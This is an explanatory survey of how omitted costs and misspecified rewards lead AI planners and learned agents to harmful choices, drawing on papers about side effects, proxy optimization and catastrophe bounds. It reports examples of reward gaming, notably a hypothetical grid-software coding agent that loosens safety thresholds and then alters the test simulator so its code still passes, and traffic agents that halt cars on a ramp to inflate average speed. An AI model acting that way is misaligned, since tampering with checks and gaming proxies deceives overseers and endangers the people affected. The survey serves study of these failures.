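# Side effects missing from the cost models that AI planners use to rank actions

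## How a planner ranks actions, and what its costs can leave out

A planner is a system that compares possible actions, or sequences of actions, and chooses the one with the lowest estimated cost. Examples include a navigation unit that picks a route and the software that steers a warehouse robot or decides when a driverless car changes lanes. The estimate comes from a cost model, a rule that gives each action or plan a number. People write the rule by hand, or a program learns it from data. Anything the rule leaves out has no influence on the choice. If a delivery van's cost model counts only minutes, then worn brakes, a blocked driveway and a drenched pedestrian add nothing to a route's cost. The planner can therefore calculate correctly and still pick a route that the van's owner would reject at once.

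A side effect is a change that a plan causes but that is not part of its goal. Some side effects are harmless or even welcome. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020), a survey of the field, defines negative side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones when a system operates in the open world, outside the settings in which its designers built and tested it.

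### States, actions, plans and goals

A state is a description of the world at one moment, such as that the van is at the depot, the parcel is aboard and the time is nine o'clock. The planner's state representation is the set of facts it can distinguish. An action turns one state into another and is possible only in states where its preconditions hold. A goal is a condition that the final state must satisfy, and a plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one that satisfies it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* traces this formulation to work by Herbert Simon and Saul Amarel in the 1960s.

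Symbolic planners, which reason over explicit facts, often use a compact format called STRIPS. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, describe a STRIPS state as the set of facts that are true, with everything else false. Each action has lists of preconditions, facts to add and facts to delete. The preconditions of "hand over the parcel" are that the van is at the customer's door and the parcel is aboard. The action deletes "parcel aboard" and adds "parcel delivered". Any fact that an action neither adds nor deletes stays as it was.

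Any sequence of actions that ends with the parcel delivered counts as a plan, even one that circles the city first. The description so far doesn't include costs, which the planner uses to tell good plans from bad ones.

### From costs to a ranking

Most problems have too many plans to list one by one. A common search method, A*, builds plans step by step and ranks each partial plan n by

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

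where g(n) is the cost of the steps so far and h(n) is an estimate of the cost still to come. Suppose the van's costs are minutes, and that the first leg can take it either to a bridge, 4 minutes out, or to a ring road, 6 minutes out. Straight-line distance at top speed gives a quick estimate of the rest: 5 minutes from the bridge and 2 from the ring road. The totals are 4 + 5 = 9 and 6 + 2 = 8, so the search extends the ring-road plan first. The last leg of that plan turns out to take 4 minutes instead of 2, which lifts its total to 10. The bridge plan now has the lower figure. The search extends it, finds that the remaining leg does take 5 minutes, and returns the bridge route at 9.

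A* returns the lowest-cost plan as long as h never overestimates the remaining cost, but it counts only the costs in the model. If h is too low, the search corrects the estimate as the plan grows by replacing it with actual leg costs, as it replaced 2 with 4 on the ring road. The search can't correct for a cost that is missing from the legs themselves, because no later step adds it.

When actions have uncertain outcomes, planners use a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each next state and the cost of the step for every state and action. A policy, which assigns an action to each state, replaces the fixed plan, and the planner ranks policies by expected total cost. Suppose the bridge opens for ships one time in five, adding 10 minutes, and there is no way to know this before the van arrives. The bridge route then takes 9 minutes with probability 0.8 and 19 minutes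 with probability 0.2, so its expected time is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 19 = 11 minutes. The ring road now ranks first because it always takes 10 minutes.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by trial and error, usually works with rewards. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, set out the correspondence between the two vocabularies. A reward function R gives a number to each step from one state to the next. The sum of these numbers over a whole trajectory τ, such as one drive, is the return G(τ), and the score of a policy π is its expected return:

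J(π) = E[G(τ)].

Motion planning and control theory use costs, which are rewards multiplied by −1. The bridge and the ring road have expected returns of −11 and −10, so maximizing reward selects the ring road, as minimizing cost does. Leaving a penalty out of a reward function is the same fault as leaving the corresponding cost out of a cost function. The fault can also occur in a language-model agent whose training reward comes from a verifier, a program that decides whether the agent completed its task. If the verifier awards 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, any change the agent makes that the verifier does not check has no effect on the agent's reward.

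An action's estimated cost is the figure the cost model assigns to it. Its true cost includes everything that the affected people care about. The omitted cost is the difference between the two that results from leaving something out, rather than from random error. If traffic makes a 9-minute route take 8 minutes one day and 10 the next, the errors cancel over many trips. But if each trip also causes 40 cents' worth of brake wear that the model omits, the estimate is too low every time, and better data on travel times won't correct it. Whether the omitted cost changes the ranking depends on how much it differs between the options.

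### Maintenance, downstream costs and harm outside the task

Even a familiar task like driving involves many costs. Knox and colleagues list progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, vehicle wear and the passengers' experience. They also list effects outside the vehicle, on people in other cars, pedestrians, cyclists, the public body that builds and maintains the roads, pollution and the climate. An item left out of the cost model has no influence on how actions are ranked. For example, if the model counts progress but ignores the passengers, the learned driving may accelerate and lurch in ways that they dislike, because driving smoothly does not improve its score.

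A planner's cost model can leave out maintenance costs, such as the later upkeep, wear or repair that an action causes. For example, a driver who brakes late at every light arrives slightly earlier but has to replace the brake pads much sooner. Knox and colleagues point out that a penalty on repair costs discourages driving styles that increase wear, while a penalty on collisions alone would not.

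A downstream cost falls later, or on another person, team or process. Klassen and colleagues give the example of roommates who share a kitchen but cook separately. A cook who minimizes the time to his own dinner leaves the pans in the sink, and the next cook loses time as a result. They also describe a robot that keeps the screwdriver after finishing its job, which may suit the robot's next task but obstructs everyone else who needs a screwdriver.

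A planner's actions can harm people or things that have no part in its task. Saisubramanian and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an autonomous car that has been carefully tested for yielding to pedestrians and obeying traffic rules, but doesn't slow down for puddles and splashes people on the pavement. If the car optimizes travel time, driving fast through the water is the optimal choice. The car could have passed all its safety tests, since none of them checked for splashing.

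These categories overlap. When a heavy lorry breaks up the road surface, the repair is a maintenance cost, and also a downstream cost because the road authority pays for it. The distinction is still useful because different people have the missing information for each category. A fleet mechanic can calculate the cost of brake wear from invoices, and the next cook can complain. The pedestrian usually has no way to reach the car's designers, so harm outside the task is the most likely to go unrecorded.

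### Where in the model the omission sits

A designer who knows what is missing still needs to know how it was left out before deciding what to repair. The van's planner, for instance, can leave out brake wear in three ways.

The state representation may have no variable for a side effect, such as wear on a van's brake pads. If the planner tracks only position, time and the parcel's location, then a van with new pads and a van with worn ones are in the same state, and no choice of weights can give them different costs. Someone has to add the variable, and often a sensor to measure it. Saisubramanian and colleagues observe that a system's representation may include only the features relevant to its assigned task, which limits what the system can later learn about its side effects. Klassen and colleagues similarly note that people typically design symbolic planning domains by hand for specific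 tasks, often without the symbols needed to represent many side effects.

In other models the variable exists but has no cost attached. The van's planner tracks pad thickness and correctly predicts that hard braking reduces it, but still ranks plans by how many minutes they take. Similarly, a robot that scratches a wall while moving a box can register the scratch with its sensors but have nothing in its model that marks it as undesirable. Fixing this requires adding a cost for the effect, either directly or through a person's feedback. The problem may become more common in symbolic planning. Klassen and colleagues expect more general-purpose domain descriptions, perhaps learned from data, to include more facts and so expose many more side effects. Such descriptions let the planner represent these effects but don't specify which ones matter. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*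 (2022) similarly argues that incomplete objectives may become an important issue for future symbolic planners.

Finally, a cost may fall beyond the planning horizon, the point after which the planner stops counting costs. Suppose the model includes the pad thickness and a $200 bill for new pads when the old ones reach their limit, but the planner looks ahead only one trip. On nearly every trip, the bill comes too late to be counted. The designer can lengthen the horizon or add a charge based on the van's condition at the end of each trip. If hard braking wears out a set of pads in 500 trips, that charge is $200 / 500 = $0.40 a trip.

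Discounting, which shrinks each future cost by a constant factor per step, creates a milder version of the same gap. With a factor of 0.99, a $200 bill 500 steps away adds about $1.30 to the total. Knox and colleagues note that researchers generally consider undiscounted totals correct for tasks with a definite end, such as a drive. Yet nearly all the driving papers Knox and colleagues reviewed discounted future reward, because doing so helps the learning algorithm.

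A planner can also miss a side effect that occurs well within its horizon if it evaluates only the final state of a plan. Klassen and McIlraith, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, describe a shopping trip where it is efficient to leave the front door open and lock it on returning. The door is locked at the start and the end, so comparing those two states shows no change, although the house stood open for an hour. Their alternative compares the state after each step with the initial state and adds up the differences.

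A repair that doesn't match the gap in the model has no effect. If the model assigns no cost to a variable, extending the horizon to five hundred steps still gives that variable a total cost of zero. Adding a cost for pad thickness does nothing if the planner has no variable for it. Designers also can't expect to close every gap in advance. A later journal paper, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022), calls incomplete models inevitable for systems that operate in the open world.

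### Failures of prediction and failures of valuation

Symbolic planning has three older problems with incomplete descriptions of what actions do. The frame problem is the difficulty of stating what an action leaves unchanged without writing it all out. If the only rules are that painting an object changes its colour and moving it changes its position, classical logic does not license the conclusion that an object painted blue and then moved to the garden is still blue. That conclusion needs another rule saying that moving an object doesn't change its colour. Writing such rules for M actions and N properties takes almost M × N statements, or close to 1,000 for 20 actions and 50 properties. The usual solution is a default rule that an action changes nothing unless there is evidence to the contrary, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes the technical problem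 as more or less solved. The qualification problem is that nobody can list every precondition of an action. In John McCarthy's example, turning the ignition key won't start a car that has a potato in its tailpipe. The ramification problem concerns indirect effects, such as a person's shirt entering a room when the person does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* describes a robot that pulls a wagon out of a room to save the spare battery on it from a time bomb, but the bomb is on the wagon too.

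An incomplete objective is a different fault from a failure of prediction. A planner could solve all three problems, predict every consequence of driving through the puddle, and still do it, because predicting a consequence does not assign it a penalty. Even if every penalty is set correctly, a planner can overlook one by failing to predict the consequence it applies to. A robot with a heavy penalty for moving bombs would still pull out the wagon if its model did not connect the wagon's movement with the bomb's.

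Klassen and McIlraith nonetheless see a similarity. In each case someone must fill in what nobody stated, and solutions often do so by minimizing something, such as the number of changes. For objectives, the corresponding idea is a frame condition, which requires everything outside the requested change to stay as it was. The default rule in logic lets us infer that a moved chair will keep its colour, while a frame condition requires the planner to move it without scraping off the paint.

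Saisubramanian and colleagues argue that a negative side effect does not prove that a system's objective conflicts with what its users want. Researchers call such a conflict a value alignment problem, and the paper accepts that systems with one are more likely to produce negative side effects. Its example is a group of autonomous cars in Boston that were programmed not to run into obstacles and stopped when local seagulls stood in the street and did not move. The users did want the cars to avoid obstacles. The fault was in the cars' predictions, because they lacked the knowledge that a vehicle can edge forward, startle the birds and drive on. Developers later added that knowledge. A designer who had blamed the objective and lowered the penalty for hitting obstacles would have made the cars worse.

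They add that some side effects are unavoidable, and that users who learn this may accept the system as it is. One can object that an objective that omits something users mind is by definition out of line with their aims. That objection fits the puddle car, whose users would presumably rather not soak anyone, but not the seagulls, where no change to the action costs would have given the planner information about what birds do when a car creeps towards them.

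### Seven properties of negative side effects

Side effects also differ in ways that affect what anyone can do about them. Saisubramanian and colleagues classify them by seven properties.

| Property | Values | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | Splashing pedestrians is significant; missing a construction worker's hand signals is safety-critical |
| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | Repainting removes marks on a wall; a broken vase stays broken |
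| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | Splashing is unavoidable if every road to the destination has puddles |
| Frequency | Common or rare | A robot that dirties rugs when it pushes boxes does so often in a house full of rugs |
| Stochasticity | Deterministic or probabilistic | A robot that slips while pushing a box scratches the wall in 20% of slips |
| Observability | Full, partial or none | A robot's sensors may or may not register the scratch |
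| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or does not | The seagulls halt the trip; the splash does not |

The severity of a side effect largely determines whether a system can stay in service. A system with a safety-critical side effect needs a redesign and extensive evaluation before it is deployed again, whereas a car that splashes people can keep running while its designers adjust its behaviour. The survey conjectures, without giving a count, that many side effects are like the splashing, serious enough to need attention but not serious enough to withdraw the product.

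Several of these properties depend on the setting as well as the machine. The box-pushing robot's side effect may be common in one house and rare in the next, and the splash becomes avoidable if one dry road is available. When a side effect is unavoidable, somebody must set the slack, which is how much task performance the planner may give up to reduce the harm. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that this depends on the users' tolerance and is hard to settle when the task and the harm are measured in different units, such as minutes and wet coats. Reversing a side effect can also cost money. The robot that marks the wall may be unable to repaint it, and the painter's bill is then a maintenance cost.

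As the scratch missing from the cost model shows, a system needs more than a working sensor to observe a side effect. What else it needs depends on who identifies the harm. If a person gives feedback, observing the conditions that trigger the effect may be enough. A system that has to recognize harm on its own needs much broader knowledge of the world.

Exclusivity, or whether a side effect stops the task, matters most for finding omissions. A side effect that stops the task is easy to notice because the task fails. One that leaves the task intact is hard to identify at the design stage, since every test of task completion still passes. Six of the ten approaches that the survey compares deal specifically with side effects that do not interfere with the task. Eight of the ten deal specifically with deterministic effects, so most are not designed to handle a scratch that follows only one slip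 in five.

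## When a missing cost changes the choice

A planner with an incomplete cost model often still chooses correctly. An omission changes the choice only if the missing cost is greater for the action the planner picks than for an alternative, by more than the gap between their modeled costs.

### The reversal condition

Write Ĉ(a) for the estimated cost of an action a and O(a) for its omitted cost. Its true cost is then

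C(a) = Ĉ(a) + O(a).

The planner picks a over b when Ĉ(a) < Ĉ(b). This is a mistake when C(a) > C(b), and substituting the sums into that inequality gives

O(a) − O(b) > Ĉ(b) − Ĉ(a).

A planner picks the wrong action when that action's omitted costs exceed the alternative's by more than the estimated saving. Suppose a van's planner counts only time and fuel, and estimates $10 for the route through town and $12 for the ring road. It leaves out brake wear and the nuisance of double parking, which add $5 to the town route and $1 to the ring road. The planner chooses the town route to save $2, but that route's omitted costs are $4 higher, so its true cost is $15, compared with $13 for the ring road.

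Only the difference in omitted cost between the routes matters. If the planner left out $5 on both routes, the true costs would be $15 and $17, and the town route would still be the right choice. The same holds if it left out $500 on both. But leaving out $2.01 on the town route alone would make the planner's choice wrong. Omissions proportional to the estimates are harmless. If every true cost is 30% above its estimate, the routes cost $13 and $15.60, and the town route is still cheaper.

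An omission that looks uniform can affect plans unequally. If the planner leaves out $1 for each leg of a journey, a three-leg plan estimated at $10 really costs $13, while a seven-leg plan estimated at $9 costs $16, so the planner picks the more expensive one. Doing nothing is often an option too, and the omitted cost may not apply to it. Suppose cancelling the delivery costs $14 in refunds, and the estimates for both routes leave out $5. The planner sends the van out for an estimated $10, but the trip really costs $15, which is $1 more than cancelling.

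A designer who can bound the omitted cost can also bound the loss from leaving it out. If the cost is between $1 and $5 for every option, the planner's choice is at most $4 worse than the best one, and an option that leads by more than $4 in the estimates is certainly the best. The designer can use these bounds to decide quickly whether the omitted cost is worth measuring precisely.

### What more search does

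Real planners compare far more than two options. Adding candidates cannot lead to a worse choice if the cost model is complete. When the model omits some costs, the effect of adding candidates depends on whether plans with low modeled costs tend to have high omitted costs.

Suppose the estimated and omitted costs of candidate actions follow a joint normal distribution, so the average of one changes linearly with the other. If their standard deviations are 1 and 4 and their correlation is −0.5, each unit of estimated saving brings an average of 0.5 × 4 / 1 = 2 units of omitted cost. When the planner picks the lowest estimate from 10 independent candidates, the estimated cost is on average 1.54 below the mean and the omitted cost is 3.08 above it, so the total cost is 1.54 higher than the average candidate's. With 100 candidates, the estimated cost is 2.51 below the mean and the omitted cost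 is 5.02 above it, so the total is 2.51 higher.

| Candidates compared | Estimated cost | Omitted cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −1.54 | +3.08 | +1.54 |
| 100 | −2.51 | +5.02 | +2.51 |
| 1,000 | −3.24 | +6.48 | +3.24 |

A planner that picked at random would do better than one that searched. To state the general condition, let σ_E and σ_O be the standard deviations of estimated and omitted cost, ρ their correlation, and m the average distance of the lowest draw below the mean. Search changes the expected true cost by

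−m(σ_E + ρσ_O),

which is an increase whenever ρσ_O < −σ_E. This is the same as saying that estimated and true cost are negatively correlated across the candidates. With standard deviations of 1 and 4, the break-even correlation is −0.25. At −0.2, the best of 100 candidates has an estimated cost 2.51 below average and an omitted cost 2.01 above it. Search still helps there, but it delivers only a fifth of the saving that the planner reports.

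A cost model can be right about almost every option and still lead a thorough search to choose a bad one. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that controls two railway switches and so has four possible settings. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a collision. The program assigns the same values to the first three but values the collision at 1.0, so a search over all four settings selects it. Twenty switches would have over a million settings, and the program could overvalue any one of them.

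### The optimizer's curse

The option with the lowest estimate also tends to cost more than estimated when nothing is missing from the model. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse. Suppose each estimate equals the true cost plus a random error that averages zero. The lowest estimate is then probably low partly because of its error. If true costs and errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, the estimates have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The lowest of 10 estimates is then 2.18 below average, but that option's true cost is only 1.09 below average. With 100 candidates, the figures are 3.55 and 1.77.

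The planner overstates its savings in both cases, but the larger search still finds the better option. Independent errors take away part of the apparent saving, and never more than all of it. An omitted cost can take away more than the whole saving, and in the example above it took away twice as much. An analyst can correct for the optimizer's curse by moving every estimate towards the average, by half in this example. This corrects the overstatement but keeps the options in the same order, so it can't repair a ranking that an omission has reversed.

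Learned reward functions can have the same fault in mirror image, by giving credit for something worthless. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) represents a reward learned from people's choices as

r = αq + (1 − α)s,

where q is how acceptable an output really is, s is a spurious feature that the preference data happen to reward, and α is the weight on the true part. Training a text generator to score highly on r favours outputs with a high s as well as those with a high q. The paper includes a two-point example in which this training lowers the share of acceptable outputs, although the reward looked predictive beforehand.

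### Attributes that compete for resources

Scarcity is one reason to expect the negative correlation assumed in the normal calculation. Time, money and attention are limited, and a planner can move them from things the cost model doesn't count to things it does without adding to the estimated cost. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models this mathematically.

The model represents the world by L attributes, s = (s₁, …, s_L), all of which matter to a person. The person's utility U(s), which corresponds to true cost with the sign reversed, is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Because resources are limited, only states with K(s) ≤ 0 are feasible, where K is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Each attribute i has a lower bound b_i. The person gives a robot a proxy utility that depends on only J of the attributes, with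 J < L. The robot changes the state continuously, passes only through feasible states, and eventually drives the proxy utility to its highest feasible value, or keeps increasing it forever if it has no maximum. The model assumes nothing else about how the robot works.

Theorem 1 shows that if the proxy is continuous and strictly increasing and the state converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the state would not yet have converged.

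"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends content. The designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. No attribute can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The system starts with each attribute at 5, which reaches that limit (4 × 5² = 100) and gives the highest possible utility, 20. If it then optimizes a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement, diversity and well-being fall to zero and the other two rise to √50 ≈ 7.07 each. The proxy rises from 10 to 14.1, while utility falls from 20 to 14.1. Utility would end at 17.3 with a proxy that counted three of the attributes, and at 10 with a proxy that counted one.

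The starting point affects what a designer sees. Suppose the system begins with 1 each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a utility of 16. As it shifts resources evenly from the second pair to the first, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, and then falls to 14.1. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 10 to 14.1. A designer who checked the system halfway would find that both utility and the proxy had risen, and might reasonably conclude that the proxy was a good one.

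### When the loss has no limit

The loss from 20 to 14.1 is bounded, but Theorem 2 gives the conditions for losses of any size. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require that, for every utility level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or bad. Then for any level u, any continuous and strictly increasing proxy that omits at least one attribute, and any omitted attribute k, there is a threshold B such that if the floor b_k is below B, optimizing the proxy eventually brings utility down to u or lower. Conversely, without compactness, this guarantee fails for at least one proxy.

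If the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact, one of them has the highest proxy score in the set. From that state, the robot can lower attribute k a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, provided k is above its floor. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state in the set, so if the robot keeps raising its score, utility must eventually fall below u and stay there. The set is typically compact when each attribute has diminishing returns, meaning that further increases add less and less utility for the resources they use.

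The threshold B depends on u, because a lower target for utility needs a lower floor. With every floor at zero, utility in the content example can never fall below zero. Lowering the floors wouldn't make the loss unlimited either, because no state that satisfies the constraint has a utility below −20. K is a sum of squares in this example, so it grows as an attribute falls below zero, which breaks the assumption that K always rises with each attribute. The example therefore only partly meets the conditions of Theorem 2, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as meeting them.

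Under a different constraint, the loss in utility can grow without limit even though the proxy's gain is bounded. The exponentials of the four attributes can add up to at most 4, and every attribute starts at 0, for a utility of 0. Two attributes are then optimized, and the other two fall to a floor b. The optimized attributes can never exceed ln 2 ≈ 0.69 each, so together they add at most 1.39. Utility ends at −1.02 when b is −1, at −18.6 when b is −10, and at −198.6 when b is −100.

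Which omissions are worth worrying about depends on how bad the ignored thing can get. A robot whose cost model ignores a vase can break it only once. The possible loss is much larger when the ignored thing can keep getting worse, or when its worst condition is ruinous.

Including every attribute in the proxy does not remove the problem if the weights are wrong. Cross and colleagues extend the model to proxies that rise with all the attributes but trade them off differently from the person. They prove that when the feasible set is bounded, some such proxy leads to a utility of η or less if and only if some point on the Pareto frontier has a utility that low. The Pareto frontier is the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling. In the content example with floors at zero, the worst frontier point puts all the resources into one attribute, for a utility of 10. With a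 less extreme proxy, a weighted sum with weights of 10, 1, 1 and 1, the system ends at 9.85 of the first attribute and 0.99 of each of the others. The utility is then 12.8, which is still lower than the 14.1 it reached when two attributes were missing.

Cross and colleagues stress that they prove catastrophic proxies exist but don't show how often training would produce one. Estimating that frequency would require a probability distribution over the proxies a designer might end up with. They also report a criticism by Neth (2026), who found Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result insightful but objected that it covers only proxies with whole attributes missing.

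### Changing the proxy along the way

Both theorems assume that the person sets the proxy once and doesn't intervene afterward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study what happens when, at regular intervals, the person can check the state and replace the proxy or switch the robot off. This doesn't help much if the robot might do anything that raises its score. It could destroy a great deal of one attribute to gain slightly more of another before the person could respond, so the only safe instruction is to switch off at once.

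The result improves if the robot is efficient, meaning it lowers a missing attribute only to free resources for attributes in the proxy. The person then needs to know each attribute's sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. Theorem 3 also assumes that U is concave, K is convex and both are smooth. If the proxy contains the J attributes with the strictly highest sensitivities, and values them as U does when the missing attributes stay at their current levels, then any change near the current state that raises the proxy also raises true utility. The person can keep updating the proxy this way as long as the robot moves slowly compared with the time between updates.

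In the content example, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). Revenue and engagement start at 1, with a sensitivity of 0.5, while diversity and well-being start at 7, with a sensitivity of 0.07, so revenue and engagement belong in the proxy at first. When revenue and engagement reach 6, diversity and well-being have fallen to 3.74 and have the higher sensitivity, 0.134 against 0.083. The person should have changed the proxy when all four attributes were at 5 and equally sensitive.

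If the robot can also hold the missing attributes constant, as impact penalties aim to do, the person can do even better. A proxy that always includes the most and least sensitive attributes leads to the best feasible state. But someone has to observe all the attributes and know their sensitivities. A designer who has never thought of community well-being can't notice that it has become the most sensitive attribute, and will keep giving the robot the wrong proxy.

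### Experiments with stronger learners

Theorems about perfect optimizers don't show whether ordinary learning programs optimize well enough to do damage. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this in four simulators: highway traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards, trained programs on them by reinforcement learning, and scored the programs on the true reward. Some proxies gave a goal the wrong weight, some replaced one measure with another or left one out, and one measured the right thing in too small an area.

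The main experiments varied the number of parameters in the neural networks by two to four orders of magnitude. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those five it fell abruptly at a particular size.

| Simulator | Fault in the proxy | True reward fell with size | Abrupt fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty on acceleration too low | No | No |
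| Traffic | Penalty on lane changes too low | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Weight on health too low | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Weight on smooth movement too low | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Yes | No |

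The traffic case shows how measuring average speed but not commute time can change the choice. Small networks learned to merge their cars onto the highway, which briefly slowed the traffic already there. Larger networks learned to stop their cars on the ramp. This raised average speed because the many cars on the highway never had to slow down, but the people in the stopped cars couldn't get to work and the average commute became much longer.

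Two of the other cases involve costs that the proxy left out. In the COVID-19 simulator, the proxy included public health and the economy but not politics. Larger networks tightened restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. But they also imposed strict rules when the public could see few signs of illness, which had a political cost under the true reward. In the insulin simulator, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar by giving more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and found the larger networks' treatment more expensive overall. At those prices, one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 units. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whose costs are used. Pan and colleagues consider a patient with little money, but a wealthier patient might gladly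 pay for the lower risk.

The experiments also measured an agent's strength by how long it trained and how finely it could control its actions. With the Riverraid proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, larger networks did no harm, but longer training raised the true reward at first and eventually lowered it. In the traffic simulator, finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same and reduced the true reward.

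Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs, both early in training and at the point of highest proxy reward. It was positive in nearly every case, including cases where the true reward fell, which suggests that the proxies were not generally poor from the start. The only negative correlation they found came from replacing commuting time with speed. The joint normal model is too optimistic here because it assumes that two costs are related in the same way among extreme plans as among ordinary ones.

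They also tested whether a program could spot the bad policies without access to the true reward, by comparing their actions with those of a policy that people had judged acceptable. On a measure where guessing scores 50%, every detector scored below 60% on at least one task.

These experiments date from an earlier period of AI and used small networks in simulators. The acceptable policy in one traffic task had just four hidden units. Later work supports the central finding. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reused the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators and added a task in which a language model learns from human feedback. In each setting, Laidlaw and colleagues started with a base policy, such as a standard model of human driving, and confirmed that proxy and true reward were positively correlated in the situations it encountered. In all four settings, training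 on the proxy alone produced a lower true reward than the base policy did. The study wasn't a strict replication and doesn't confirm the abrupt falls, because it compared trained policies with a starting policy, not small networks with large ones.

### Fixed objectives and very capable agents

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective tends to cause a catastrophe when the objective depends only on outcomes. The paper calls such objectives consequentialist, unlike those that judge the actions themselves, such as a reward for imitating a person. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid. It is rewarded for fewer outages and for code that passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold,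 so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The reward omits the risk of a large blackout, and each change that raises this risk also improves the score.

A designer could patch the reward to forbid both changes. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually prevent a particular failure once they know about it. Their argument is about how much a designer would have to communicate to rule out every failure in advance.

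In their model, the designer's true reward gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The agent receives a proxy reward, learns how the environment works, and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. They count any result below a safety threshold v as catastrophic, and they place v between two reference points. One is the best expected result from a policy chosen without any information, as when a robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there. The other, which they take to be far worse, is the expected result when a very capable agent maximizes an objective unrelated to what the designer wants.

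Theorem 1 gives the least information, in bits, that the proxy must contain about the true reward if the agent is to stay above the threshold on average:

information ≥ d(v, w) / p.

Here w is the value from optimizing an unrelated objective plus half the standard deviation of that value, and p is the greatest chance that a capable agent has of bringing about any single outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. The function d, a standard measure of the difference between two probabilities, is

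d(v, w) = v log₂(v/w) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − w)).

The total grows as safe outcomes become rarer. Dividing by p makes it much larger, because identifying one safe outcome isn't enough when that outcome is probably unattainable. The designer must in effect list many alternatives, so that at least one will be attainable in whatever environment the agent encounters.

The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, and that the true reward carries no information about which outcomes are attainable. It also assumes that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about the environment. A second version allows some generalization by grouping outcomes, so that all outcomes in a group share one reward and rewards are independent across groups. A further result, called Goldilocks' Law, concerns weaker agents. Suppose some of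 the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. Then if the designer can send any bits at all, however few, there is a proxy that beats the best uninformed policy when it is optimized to some limited extent. In the content example, too, utility is highest when the system has only partly optimized its proxy.

Nobody has measured the numbers that determine how worrying the bound is. If v = 0.5, w = 0.001 and p is one in a billion, then d is about 4 bits and the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. People would have to answer 4 billion yes-or-no questions to supply that much data, but it fits in half a gigabyte. Marklund and colleagues reach prohibitive totals by supposing that a single outcome takes terabytes to specify and that there are millions or billions of outcomes to list.

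A stronger objection to the independence assumption is that many of people's preferences are related. Someone who minds a scratched wall probably minds a scratched door, and an agent that learns from one case about another needs far less information than the theorem requires. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and leave most forms of generalization to later work. They reply that a group of similar outcomes may be barely easier to reach than a single one, so p would stay small, but they show this only for a deterministic environment in which all the outcomes in a group are equally attainable.

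The objective can also change over time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can sometimes keep improving the outcome by correcting the proxy, and Marklund and colleagues suggest continual learning of preferences as a possible remedy. Some deployed systems also do not maximize a reward. Developers often stop training early and then freeze the system, after which it does not explicitly optimize anything. Marklund and colleagues do not settle when such systems are safe, although they claim that their results apply to any objective produced by modern industrial methods.

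They have since changed their definition of catastrophe. In an early version of the argument, the lower reference point was the result of a capable agent pursuing an unrelated goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, call that problematic, because it builds a claim about what such an agent would achieve into the definition. Their replacement starts from the baseline value, V₀, which is what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value, V⊥, is the value of a course of events that is independent of people's preferences and has the shortest possible description as a computer program. A performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

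V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V₀.

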